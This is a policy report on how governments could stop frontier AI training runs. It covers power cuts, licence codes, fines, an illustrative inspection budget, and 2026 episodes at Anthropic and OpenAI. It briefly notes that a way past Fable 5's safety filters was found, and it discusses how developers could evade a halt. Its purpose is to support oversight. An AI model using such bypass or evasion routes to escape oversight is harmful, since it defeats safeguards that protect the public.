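The groups could exchange updates only about 313 times in 29 days, whereas ordinary training needs an exchange every few seconds. Sending text to users takes far less bandwidth. A group that sent 100,000 words a second would need about five megabits per second, half a per cent of the connection. The training methods described earlier that need few exchanges could still make some use of 313. The limit would also stop harmless work such as large climate simulations.

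How quickly licence codes stop a chip depends on how long each code lasts. If codes last 30 days and an operator renews the day before the halt is triggered, it has time for an entire 29-day run. A one-day code leaves time for at most 3.5% of that run, but a day's failure at the regulator's office would then switch off every chip in the scheme, including those serving hospitals. Codes lasting about a week might be a tolerable compromise. This choice will not arise soon, since Barnett and colleagues give control through chip features a low grade, and older chips would not support licence codes.

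Cutting the power stops any chip, but officials have to do it at the breakers inside the site, because batteries and generators can replace grid power. Perez warns that an abrupt cut may corrupt the records inspectors need. The safer sequence is to save the model, end the job, copy the records and then open the breakers that feed the AI servers.

Many data centres rent space to several tenants, so the same building may hold a cluster of AI chips, a bank's payment system and a hospital's patient records. If those machines share a power supply or cooling system, officials can't switch off the cluster without interrupting the others. The bank may have a second site ready to take over, but a small hospital may have to go back to paper and postpone operations. A judge who hears about that will also be more inclined to suspend the order. The problem is probably worst for small clusters, because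 1,000 H100s can fit in part of a shared building, while a cluster of 100,000 will usually have buildings to itself.

Operators could limit the disruption from a shutdown by putting AI servers on separate, labelled breakers and cooling loops, and by giving the regulator a list of neighbours who need warning. These steps would cost little compared with an outage. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that considered the downsides of stopping.

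### The order of 12 June 2026

No government has yet halted a training run by order. The closest case involved two finished models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations with fewer filters.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way past Fable's filters. Officials spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic complied only after receiving a written order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access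 to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and about a day after Amazon contacted officials.

The Commerce Department could move so fast because the procedure already existed. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter is binding immediately, without the usual public consultation, and BIS had used them to block chip sales to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Wilful breaches of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

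The legal basis was much weaker than the procedure. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet barred all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the statute establishes that using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives an answer and never sees the weights. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But he notes that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

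Commerce had told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to a service that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available. Rozenshtein observes that the order might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

Commerce and Anthropic then had to work out the terms for resuming. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI researchers tested it. Some American organisations regained Mythos on 26 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report, so the two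 sides never agreed that the evidence justified a shutdown. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the government had no proportionate remedy available.

The episode is good evidence that a company can obey within hours, but weaker evidence about whether officials could stop training. Anthropic controlled access from its own servers, and anyone with an account could see that the models were unavailable. Customers don't notice when a training run stops or quietly restarts. Anthropic also kept the weights and lost only some weeks of sales, while a developer ordered to stop training may believe it is giving up the most valuable model it will ever make.

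### OpenAI's promise to halt

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own rule about stopping development. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model at the "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model.

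Perez reports that OpenAI then paused the activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, moved the model into isolated test environments and continued development. OpenAI's announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), supports that account. The company wrote that it was acting so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely".

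Perez relies on that announcement of 7 August, but OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many activities involving Astra, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI attributed these decisions to the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, writes that the company had never paused any development over safety until then. Perez is right that development continued, but OpenAI paused more of it than his account suggests.

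Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The commitment applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, but OpenAI said only that Astra may have reached it. The commitment also ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it has not yet installed them. OpenAI made both judgements itself and did not mention, in either announcement, an outside check that the runs had stopped. A halt law should specify whether a halt is required when a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, and should let someone other than the developer decide when the halt ends.

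### Fines and the gain from cheating

A fine deters a developer that is weighing costs and benefits if

p × F > G

where p is the probability of being caught, F the fine and G the gain from finishing the forbidden run. If the gain is $1 billion and the chance of being caught is 50%, the fine has to exceed $2 billion. Existing fines are nowhere near that for most developers.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters at a 50% chance |
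|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $500,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | $500,000, then $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion |

A company would need a turnover of about $67 billion for the European fine to reach $2 billion. The fines also punish different conduct from what a halt would forbid. SB 53 comes closest to covering a halt, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If OpenAI's promise to halt is part of such a framework, breaking it could cost $1 million per violation, about the price of renting 100,000 chips for five hours.

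The authorities can also take away the gain by seizing the finished model. The developer then profits only if nobody catches it, and the fine has to satisfy

F > G × (1 − p) ÷ p

With the same gain and a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 billion fine is now enough. Raising that chance to 90% lowers the required fine to about $111 million. Better inspection therefore deters more than a very large maximum fine, which a court may hesitate to impose and a young company may be unable to pay. However, how well seizure works depends on how thoroughly authorities search for copies.

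If a developer openly defies an order, the authorities already know where it is, and a daily fine makes more sense. A developer that needs another 14.5 days to gain $1 billion gains about $69 million a day, so the daily fine has to exceed that.

Prison terms deter executives who would treat a fine as a business expense. Perez recalls that Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion for programming its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and that American courts sentenced two employees to 40 and 84 months in prison. Those sentences came about two years after regulators exposed the fraud. Prosecutors will find it easier to convict the engineer who left a training job running than the director who wanted it finished, and Perez warns against blaming front-line staff for systems they don't control. The offence should cover anyone who instructs others to disobey a stop order, and the law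 should protect employees who end a job in good faith.

A regulator can withdraw a licence in a day, without waiting for a criminal trial, and the operator's landlord and electricity company then have a reason to stop providing space and power. Cutting the power is still the strongest sanction against a training run in progress. Denying the operator new chips is too slow to stop a run that needs only two more weeks to finish.

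States are much harder to punish. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. This shows that denying chips can fail to stop a determined state, but making phone chips is much less demanding than supplying a cluster of 100,000 AI processors, and the controls may still have slowed China. Other governments could stop selling chips, manufacturing equipment and spare parts, or impose wider sanctions, but none of these measures is likely to work within 29 days. Barnett and colleagues also discuss *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan by Hendrycks and others in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Sabotage might be fast enough to stop a run, but it could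 start a war.

### One trigger day, played twice

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday the responsible institutes announce that the trigger has been reached. A developer in Texas has 14.5 days left in a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s and wants to finish it. In the first version of this scenario, the country has a register, licences, meters and a halt law, and in the second it has the laws of December 2026.

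| Step | With the apparatus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the run and its operator | Officials look them up and send the order by 9:30 (estimate) | Officials ask the company, which wants a written order |
| Establish a legal basis | The finding is enough under the halt law | Commerce sends an export letter after one day, as in June; officials then need three days to find a better basis (estimate) |
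| Stop the job | The operator saves a sealed copy and ends the job by 10:30 (estimate) | The company keeps training and goes to court |
| Review | A petition within 48 hours and a decision five days later, as in the Kill Switch Act; the chips stay off | A judge suspends the order for ten days, then upholds it (estimate) |
| Confirm | Meters show the fall in power by 11:00, and inspectors seal the breakers on Tuesday (estimates) | Officials need another day to identify the right building and breakers (estimate) |
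| Training after the trigger | 1.5 hours, or 0.2% of the run | The whole remaining run, which ends half a day before officials are ready to cut the power |

The second version assumes the developer is unwilling to stop. A developer that behaved as Anthropic did in June could stop within hours of the first letter, even without the enforcement apparatus. An unregistered cluster could escape the halt in both versions.

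The ten days in court matter most in the second version. If the judge took only five, officials would reach the breakers on the tenth day, when the run was about 84% complete. The developer would have a saved copy that needed four and a half more days of training on a similar cluster, and no law would require it to put that copy under seal.

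## What it costs to keep the apparatus ready

Stopping the run in Texas within 90 minutes takes officials, records and meters that governments must pay for every year, even when no halt is in force. Two existing bodies give an idea of the expense. One runs a worldwide monitoring network for a nuclear test ban that has never entered into force, and the other keeps a register for an American military draft that the government has not used since 1973.

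### The nuclear test ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission in Vienna, the CTBTO, builds and runs the system for detecting violations. Its 2026 budget is $139.31 million, according to CTBTO's *The Organization*. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 325 staff, about two-thirds of whom work on verification.

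By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 293 of 321 planned monitoring stations, which pick up shock waves, underwater and very low-frequency sound, and radioactive particles and gases. Its head, Robert Floyd, says the system can detect a nuclear explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation.

The CTBTO's monitoring network needs constant upkeep. In 2025 more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support, and the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or might soon fail. Its communications network was available 96.6% of the time, against a target of 99.5%, mostly because of long power cuts and maintenance at some sites. Much of the equipment is near the end of its life, but member states froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's level. By the end of 2025 they had paid only about 84% of that year's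 dues, down from about 95% a year earlier, which left the CTBTO some $22 million short. In May 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the frozen budget's effect on the network's upkeep (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session*, 2026).

On-site inspection is much less advanced. No state can request an inspection until the test-ban treaty enters into force, and the inspectors' operational manual is still a draft. Only 33 of the CTBTO's 325 staff work in the inspection division. The organization relies on a list of 236 trainees and stand-in inspectors from 74 countries, whom it can use in exercises but not send on a real inspection.

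The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization held full rehearsals in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The third took place only in October and November 2026, in Namibia, after Sri Lanka had withdrawn as host. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the teams had to search about 900 square kilometres for planted sites and that the exercise cost N$150 million (roughly US$9 million). It was due to last six weeks, longer than a 29-day AI training run.

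A monitoring station sends data every day, so its operators soon notice when it fails. If inspectors never inspect anything, there is no similar way to notice that they are no longer able to. A dormant halt would have the same weakness. Its location servers and power meters would run all the time, but nobody would deliver a real stop order for years, so a failure in that step could go unnoticed.

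### The American draft register

The Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, is much cheaper. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $32.3 million and lists about 101 full-time staff. An agency summary puts the 2023 registration rate at 84%, with more than 15 million men on file (Selective Service System). The register therefore costs about $2 a year per registered man.

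The 84% registration rate is not very impressive, given that failing to register is a felony with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Roll Call. A chip register with the same coverage would miss about 3.2 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, enough for 32 clusters of 100,000 chips each. Coverage should be better for chips, since a few large companies own most of them, but the owners who matter most in a halt have a reason to avoid registering.

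A registered man may also have moved. In 1982, the GAO reviewed how current the agency's addresses were, because induction notices have to reach people promptly. Bernard Rostker, who ran the agency when registration resumed in 1980, told a national commission in 2019 that the database would be "less than useless" for an actual draft. The quotation comes from *House Hearing on Selective Service*, an article on an anti-war website, and Rostker wanted Congress to repeal the law. But he had run the system himself, and the 84% figure does not show that the database is accurate.

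Congress has told the agency to register men automatically from federal records by December 2026. The agency withdrew its proposed rules in July, as Hasbrouck (2026) reports in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration*. It had published no details of the programme by 27 November, according to COMD's *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026), a flyer from a group that opposes the draft. Peck (2026), in *Selective Service System wants to wargame the draft*, describes officials' plans to simulate the process before the national rollout.

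In the budget text, Congress forbids the agency to spend its appropriation on inducting anyone, so Congress would have to vote again before a draft could begin. That may be reasonable for a draft, which takes months, but if a halt budget had a similar clause, waiting for the vote could use up the whole 29 days. The same text lets the president exempt the agency from the usual ban on spending more than Congress has provided. A halt law would need a similar exemption, limited to the period after a trigger.

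### An illustrative yearly budget

The table estimates what the apparatus would cost per year if a single authority ran it for all the world's data centres above 10 megawatts. The low case uses the 300 sites from the earlier staffing example, and the high case uses 1,325, the top of Pilz and Heim's range. Owners of smaller clusters would file entries but receive visits only when something looked wrong.

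| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, for quarterly visits | 72 people | 318 people |
| Register, licences and reports | 40 people | 150 people |
| Search for unregistered clusters | 40 people | 150 people |
| Management and support | 76 people | 309 people |
| Cost of all these staff | 228 × $250,000 = $57 million | 927 × $485,000 = $450 million |
| Seals, cameras and meters | $250,000 per site, replaced every five years = $15 million | $500,000 per site, replaced every four years = $166 million |
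| Location servers | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Data systems | $10 million | $40 million |
| Satellite images and trade records | $5 million | $20 million |
| Training a reserve for five days a year | 3,000 people, or 75 staff-years = $19 million | 13,250 people, or 331 staff-years = $161 million |
| Large exercises at $9 million each | One every two years = $4.5 million | Two a year = $18 million |
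| **Total** | **About $113 million** | **About $870 million** |

Some of these assumptions rest on evidence. Selective Service spends about $170,000 a year per employee on pay and benefits, and the low case adds $80,000 for travel, offices and training, for a total of $250,000. The high case uses $485,000, which is what each of BIS's planned new agents and specialists would cost and may include equipment they need only once. Using $250,000 instead would cut the high case by about $300 million. The ratio of one support worker to two others comes from the CTBTO, and the location server costs come from Avellar and Grunewald. The remaining figures, including the price of equipment at each site, are guesses.

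Building the apparatus would cost about as much as running it for a year. The first set of seals, cameras and meters would cost $75 million in the low case and $663 million in the high case. Data systems might add $20 million to $100 million, and four months of inspector training might add $6 million to $51 million. Location firmware would add less than $1 million, bringing the totals to about $100 million and $815 million. Neither total includes research on tamper-resistant chips or the cost of duplicate work if the United States and China each inspected everything.

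The budgets of bodies that enforce existing treaties offer a rough check on the illustrative budget. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a total budget of about €80 million to €90 million a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recently spent around €150 million to €170 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear verification, an average of roughly €230,000 for each of the more than 700 facilities it covers. The illustrative budget allows $377,000 per site in the low case and $657,000 in the high case, so it does not look obviously too small, although many nuclear facilities need few visits.

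These costs are small compared with spending on AI data centres. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $630 billion. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales do, buyers acquired about 60% of it in the latest year. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but even at half the H100 price, buyers would have spent about $190 billion on chips that year, before paying for buildings, networks and electricity. The high case is less than 0.5% of that chip spending, and the low case is about 0.06%.

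### What companies would pay

Companies would also bear costs that appear in no government budget. If four employees at each site accompanied the inspectors for three days each quarter and spent another three days preparing, they would use 96 working days a year, or $120,000 at $1,250 a day. Across all sites, the annual total would be $36 million in the low case and $159 million in the high case. Rehearsing a shutdown for one hour a year on every chip in the world would cost another $40 million in lost computing.

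Delay could cost much more. If 12 million chips enter service each year and each could rent for $2 an hour, making them all wait one day would cost about $580 million in lost rent. Waiting 14 days, the notice period for chip transfers in MIRI's draft treaty, would cost about $8 billion, more than nine times the high-case budget. Companies can avoid nearly all of this cost if they are allowed to give notice while the chips are still at the factory or on a ship. Delays from having too few clerks could therefore cost more than employing too many.

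The risk to trade secrets is harder to price. Inspectors need floor plans, network plans and lists of training runs, all of which a competitor would like to see. To use invented numbers, if ten developers each faced a 1% chance a year of a leak costing $1 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, nearly as much as the low-case budget. With a risk of that size, it would probably be worth spending a few million dollars on secure reading rooms and on keeping detailed plans at the site.

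### The bill when a halt begins

After the trigger, the reserve has to move from practice to monitoring sites. Posting 3,000 people round the clock at 300 sites would cost about $63 million a month at the low rate, and posting 13,250 at 1,325 sites would cost about $536 million a month at the high rate. If officials switched off and sealed most sites, they could use the earlier arrangement with 630 inspectors, which would cost about $13 million a month.

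The cheapest arrangement for the government would cost everyone else the most, because it also stops permitted inference. At $2 an hour each, the world's chips bring in about $970 million a day. If the larger force allowed a tenth of them to keep serving customers for a month, it would save about $2.9 billion, more than five times its own cost. A government that spends too little on the reserve would have to keep harmless work switched off for longer, which would also make the halt less popular.

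### How readiness decays

An apparatus that nobody uses gets worse even if its budget stays the same. As training methods improve, it has to find smaller clusters, and more ordinary changes weaken it too.

Records are the first part of the apparatus to go out of date. If a tenth of the named contacts at data centres change jobs each year and nobody updates the records, 27% of the phone numbers will be wrong after three years.

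An inspectorate loses experience as staff leave. If a tenth of the inspectors leave each year, only 28% of those who took part in one large exercise would still be there 12 years later, which was the gap between the last two test ban rehearsals. The CTBTO partly makes up for this by requiring everyone on its list to pass two timed refresher tests to count as ready for the next cycle. These keep knowledge fresh, but a test taken at home does not show whether an inspector could find the right breaker in an unfamiliar building.

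Keeping equipment up to date is harder for AI than for nuclear tests, because an earthquake sensor from 2010 can still detect an explosion. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips already in service will provide only 16% of the world's AI computing power after two years. An inspector's test that relies on how fast a particular chip runs, or how much power it draws, could therefore fail on most of the machines inspectors need to check. Someone needs to buy each new chip model and adapt the tests to it before it is widely used.

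Procedures fail in ways that are hard to foresee on paper. The Selective Service System's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report and FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) records 24 training sessions in a year and more than 750 people certified through exercises. Yet the agency had not finished its list of essential tasks, which it had to validate through a full cycle of exercises, and it had a backlog of findings from earlier exercises. The plan also depends on military reservists, and the armed services decide whether to release them. Police and soldiers in a halt reserve might likewise be busy elsewhere in a crisis serious enough to trigger a halt.

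The two earlier test ban rehearsals also exposed practical problems. Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* describes recommendations drawn from them, including better logistics and better ways to combine data from different instruments. For a training halt, the equivalent tasks would be getting a team and its meters onto the site, and matching power readings with job records while the operator waits.

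Exercises help only if officials rehearse the right emergency. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. British preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19, and they judge that this made the response ineffective. Their judgment puts a lot of weight on one mistake, since Britain had other problems, but a plan built around finding people with symptoms was bound to struggle. A halt exercise that always features one giant data centre and a cooperative developer would leave officials similarly unprepared for a training run spread over 50 small sites, or one that looks like inference.

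American planners also made their scenarios too narrow. Of the 15 scenarios that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to draw up a national list of capabilities, 12 involved terrorism, and the list leaned towards those threats. Choosing exercise scenarios at random would help a halt authority avoid the same bias. A $9 million exercise every two years could test the whole chain, and unannounced drills at single sites in between would cost only slightly more than an ordinary inspection.

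### Sharing the cost with other work

The obvious way to keep people and records ready is to use them for other work in the meantime. Barnett writes that slowing AI development or steering it in a safer direction requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald write that export controls would let officials try out methods they might later need for an international agreement. They propose using signal delay as a routine first check and saving video or physical inspections for suspicious cases. They also suggest that language models could review much of the export paperwork.

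Other programs could cover a good part of the budget. If the budgets for export control, energy planning and existing AI laws paid for the location servers, the data systems and half the staff, the extra cost of being ready for a halt would fall from $113 million to about $72 million in the low case, and from $870 million to about $590 million in the high case. The remaining money would go mostly to meters, the reserve, exercises and the other half of the staff. Security agencies might also share their satellite analysts, who already look for hidden facilities.

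Some AI laws would support less of this apparatus than they seem to. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may not be directly useful for rules based on legal liability or on companies' reports under their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely largely on such reports. Both laws could help pay for an office to read the reports, but enforcing them doesn't require meters or a team that can enter a data centre at night.

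By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements to use the test ban network's data for tsunami warnings, and scientists use it to study marine life and the climate. These uses give governments a reason to keep stations running even if they doubt that the treaty will ever enter into force. But they did not prevent the budget freeze or the unpaid dues, and they do not help prepare on-site inspectors.

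A serious argument against sharing is that an agency working daily on export control will hire people who understand smuggling, design its databases around shipments and reward staff for catching illegal sales. When the halt begins, it may know far less about a cluster in Texas than about chips in Malaysia. Location checks accurate to 20 miles are enough for an export officer, so nobody presses for street addresses. The agency may also hesitate to act against a company that has given it information about buyers for years. Mengesha and colleagues warn that capabilities governments design for one scenario rarely generalise well to others.

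A separate halt agency would avoid those habits, but it would probably lose its best people, since few good engineers want to spend ten years waiting. It would also have to build its own sources in an industry that export officers already know. The draft register is a warning, because the agency that kept it had no other work and still ended up with records that a former director thought unusable.

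Sharing therefore seems better if a small halt unit has its own money and some authority over its partners. A unit of twenty people would cost $5 million a year at the low-case rate. It could decide which fields the register must contain, run the exercises and send an inspector to any site without asking the export office first. Its budget should not depend on how many smugglers the agency catches.

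## The politics of a standing apparatus

Even a halt unit with its own budget needs politicians to renew its funding every year, and most of them will leave office before anyone uses the apparatus they fund. If the chance of a trigger is 1% each year, a president who funds the apparatus for a four-year term has a 96% chance of leaving office without having needed it. The companies that file reports, admit inspectors and wait for approval to move chips know exactly how it burdens them, and so do the agencies that lose staff to it. The benefit, however, is spread over everyone and comes only if a trigger occurs.

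The apparatus can still be worth its price. Let q be the yearly chance of a trigger, d the amount by which the apparatus raises the chance that a halt works, and L the loss that a working halt prevents. The apparatus pays for itself if

q × d × L > yearly cost

With q at 1%, d at 10 percentage points and the high-case budget of $870 million, L has to exceed $870 billion for the apparatus to be worth funding. That is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, and people who fear advanced AI expect a far larger loss. But nobody can measure q or d, and a legislator who thinks q is zero will conclude from the same formula that the apparatus isn't worth funding.

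### What early action costs

Barnett argues that governments should prepare early because they may not notice when they lose the ability to restrain AI. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before developers train a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He wants governments to track hardware, keep chip production concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, and make developers report incidents, their stocks of hardware and their models' abilities. He expects these measures to impose "relatively small costs today".

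He also sorts the ways of losing control by how easily a government could reverse them. It could still overcome company lobbying or a rival's refusal of inspections. Recovering chips that have spread to many small owners would be difficult, and undoing progress in training methods would be almost impossible, so there is good reason to start with the chips.

A register and reporting duties are cheap, as the budget in the previous section suggests, but some of Barnett's other measures have drawbacks that a budget would not show. If small buyers have to rent chips instead of owning them, a few large cloud companies will decide which universities and start-ups get computing power. He also wants new chips to work only if their location can be verified. A foreign government might see that as an American off switch and buy Chinese chips instead.

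Export controls on manufacturing equipment keep production concentrated for now, but they also give China a reason to build its own industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they can buy under licence because they were trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought these companies were probably many years behind. If they catch up, nobody will be able to track new chips without China's help.

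These measures cannot keep a halt possible indefinitely either, because none of them slows the improvement of training methods. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, as assumed earlier, the 16-chip cluster threshold in MIRI's draft treaty would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to keep covering the same danger. Barnett accepts that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Early action therefore gives governments a few years, and its value depends on how they use them.

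AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) offers a reason to spend less now. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and job records. Since the companies already keep these records, the essay concludes that only political will is missing. The argument is convincing for the records, but a government would still have to find inspectors, clear them and give them a right of entry, which takes over a year by the earlier estimate. Inspectors inside known companies also can't see clusters elsewhere. For those, the essay relies on sales records, satellite images and electricity data, which governments would also have to prepare in advance.

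### Two measures that a new administration removed

The United States began to build part of the apparatus in October 2023. An executive order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with their safety test results and how they protected the weights. Anyone who held a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equal to 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power, which would have given officials a basic register of the largest American clusters.

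BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 to turn these duties into quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal.

The AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued a week before Biden left office, lasted an even shorter time. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import. Data centre operators could get more chips if they met conditions on security, reporting and how much of their computing power they placed in any one country. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule, and allies such as Poland objected to the limits on them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it in the meantime.

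Because both measures were created without Congress, they could be ended without it. Both also came too late to gain defenders. BIS had not built a permanent reporting system under the order, and most of the diffusion rule's duties had not begun, so few officials or companies stood to lose anything from repeal. The data centre conditions were also part of a disputed plan for rationing chips between countries, and they ended with it. BIS's older scheme for approving foreign data centres, from 2024, survived. Its conditions come with easier access to chips, which operators want.

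BIS addressed foreign data centres again in November 2026 with its rule on remote access, 18 months after it abandoned the diffusion rule. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter roughly quadrupled in that time. Like the diffusion rule, the new rule is an interim final rule, and a later administration could withdraw it just as easily.

### Would statute, fees or a treaty last longer?

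A statute is harder to remove because repeal requires a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The progress of the Chip Security Act suggests that Congress will pass laws on tracking chips if the purpose is to keep them out of China. However, politicians who dislike a statute can leave it in force and underfund the agency that carries it out. Draft registration has been compulsory since 1980, yet the register's former director thought its data useless.

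Fees would make the authority's funding more secure. Spread over the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, the annual budget comes to about $5.60 per chip in the low case and $43 in the high case. At $2 an hour, a chip earns $43 in less than 22 hours. Congress already requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The fee should depend on the number of chips installed. If it depended on hours of use, the authority would lose its income when a halt shut the data centres, just as it needed the most inspectors.

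Treaties do not always survive changes of policy. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both times by the president's decision. Each treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, so other governments knew the restraint was ending. But they might not notice if a country stayed in a halt treaty and let its register go out of date, so the treaty should also require regular proof that the apparatus works.

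### A conditional duty or a halt now

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks a conditional duty is easier to agree on than an immediate halt. Governments that doubt the danger can sign because they expect never to have to obey, and those that fear it can sign because they expect the duty to apply. This works well for the duty, but the apparatus is harder to agree on because a doubting government has to start paying for something it thinks it will never use. A treaty that leaves out the apparatus will therefore be easier to sign.

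MIRI's researchers want a halt now. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, advises against steps that only keep the option of a halt open, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become clearer in time. It also says that MIRI is preparing proposals for governments that prefer smaller steps; Barnett's paper is one example. Halting now and keeping the option open require the same registers and inspectors, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to wait for a trigger.

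The events of summer 2026 give MIRI's researchers some support, since neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor OpenAI's doubts about Astra led any government to order a halt. If neither was a trigger, it is hard to be confident that officials will recognise one. But the incidents also made more people willing to prepare, and it would be wasteful to refuse their help because they do not yet want a halt.

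A dormant halt also warns anyone who plans to evade it. Barnett notes that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep training in secret. Under a conditional treaty, they could have years to do so. The register and the tracking of new chips should therefore take effect at once, even if the treaty's other provisions wait.

An immediate halt would leave less time to hide chips, but the two most important governments, the United States and China, are not offering one. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

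### The White House accord and self-regulation

The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

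The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when a government task force set them. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The task force also has the job of preventing "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*).

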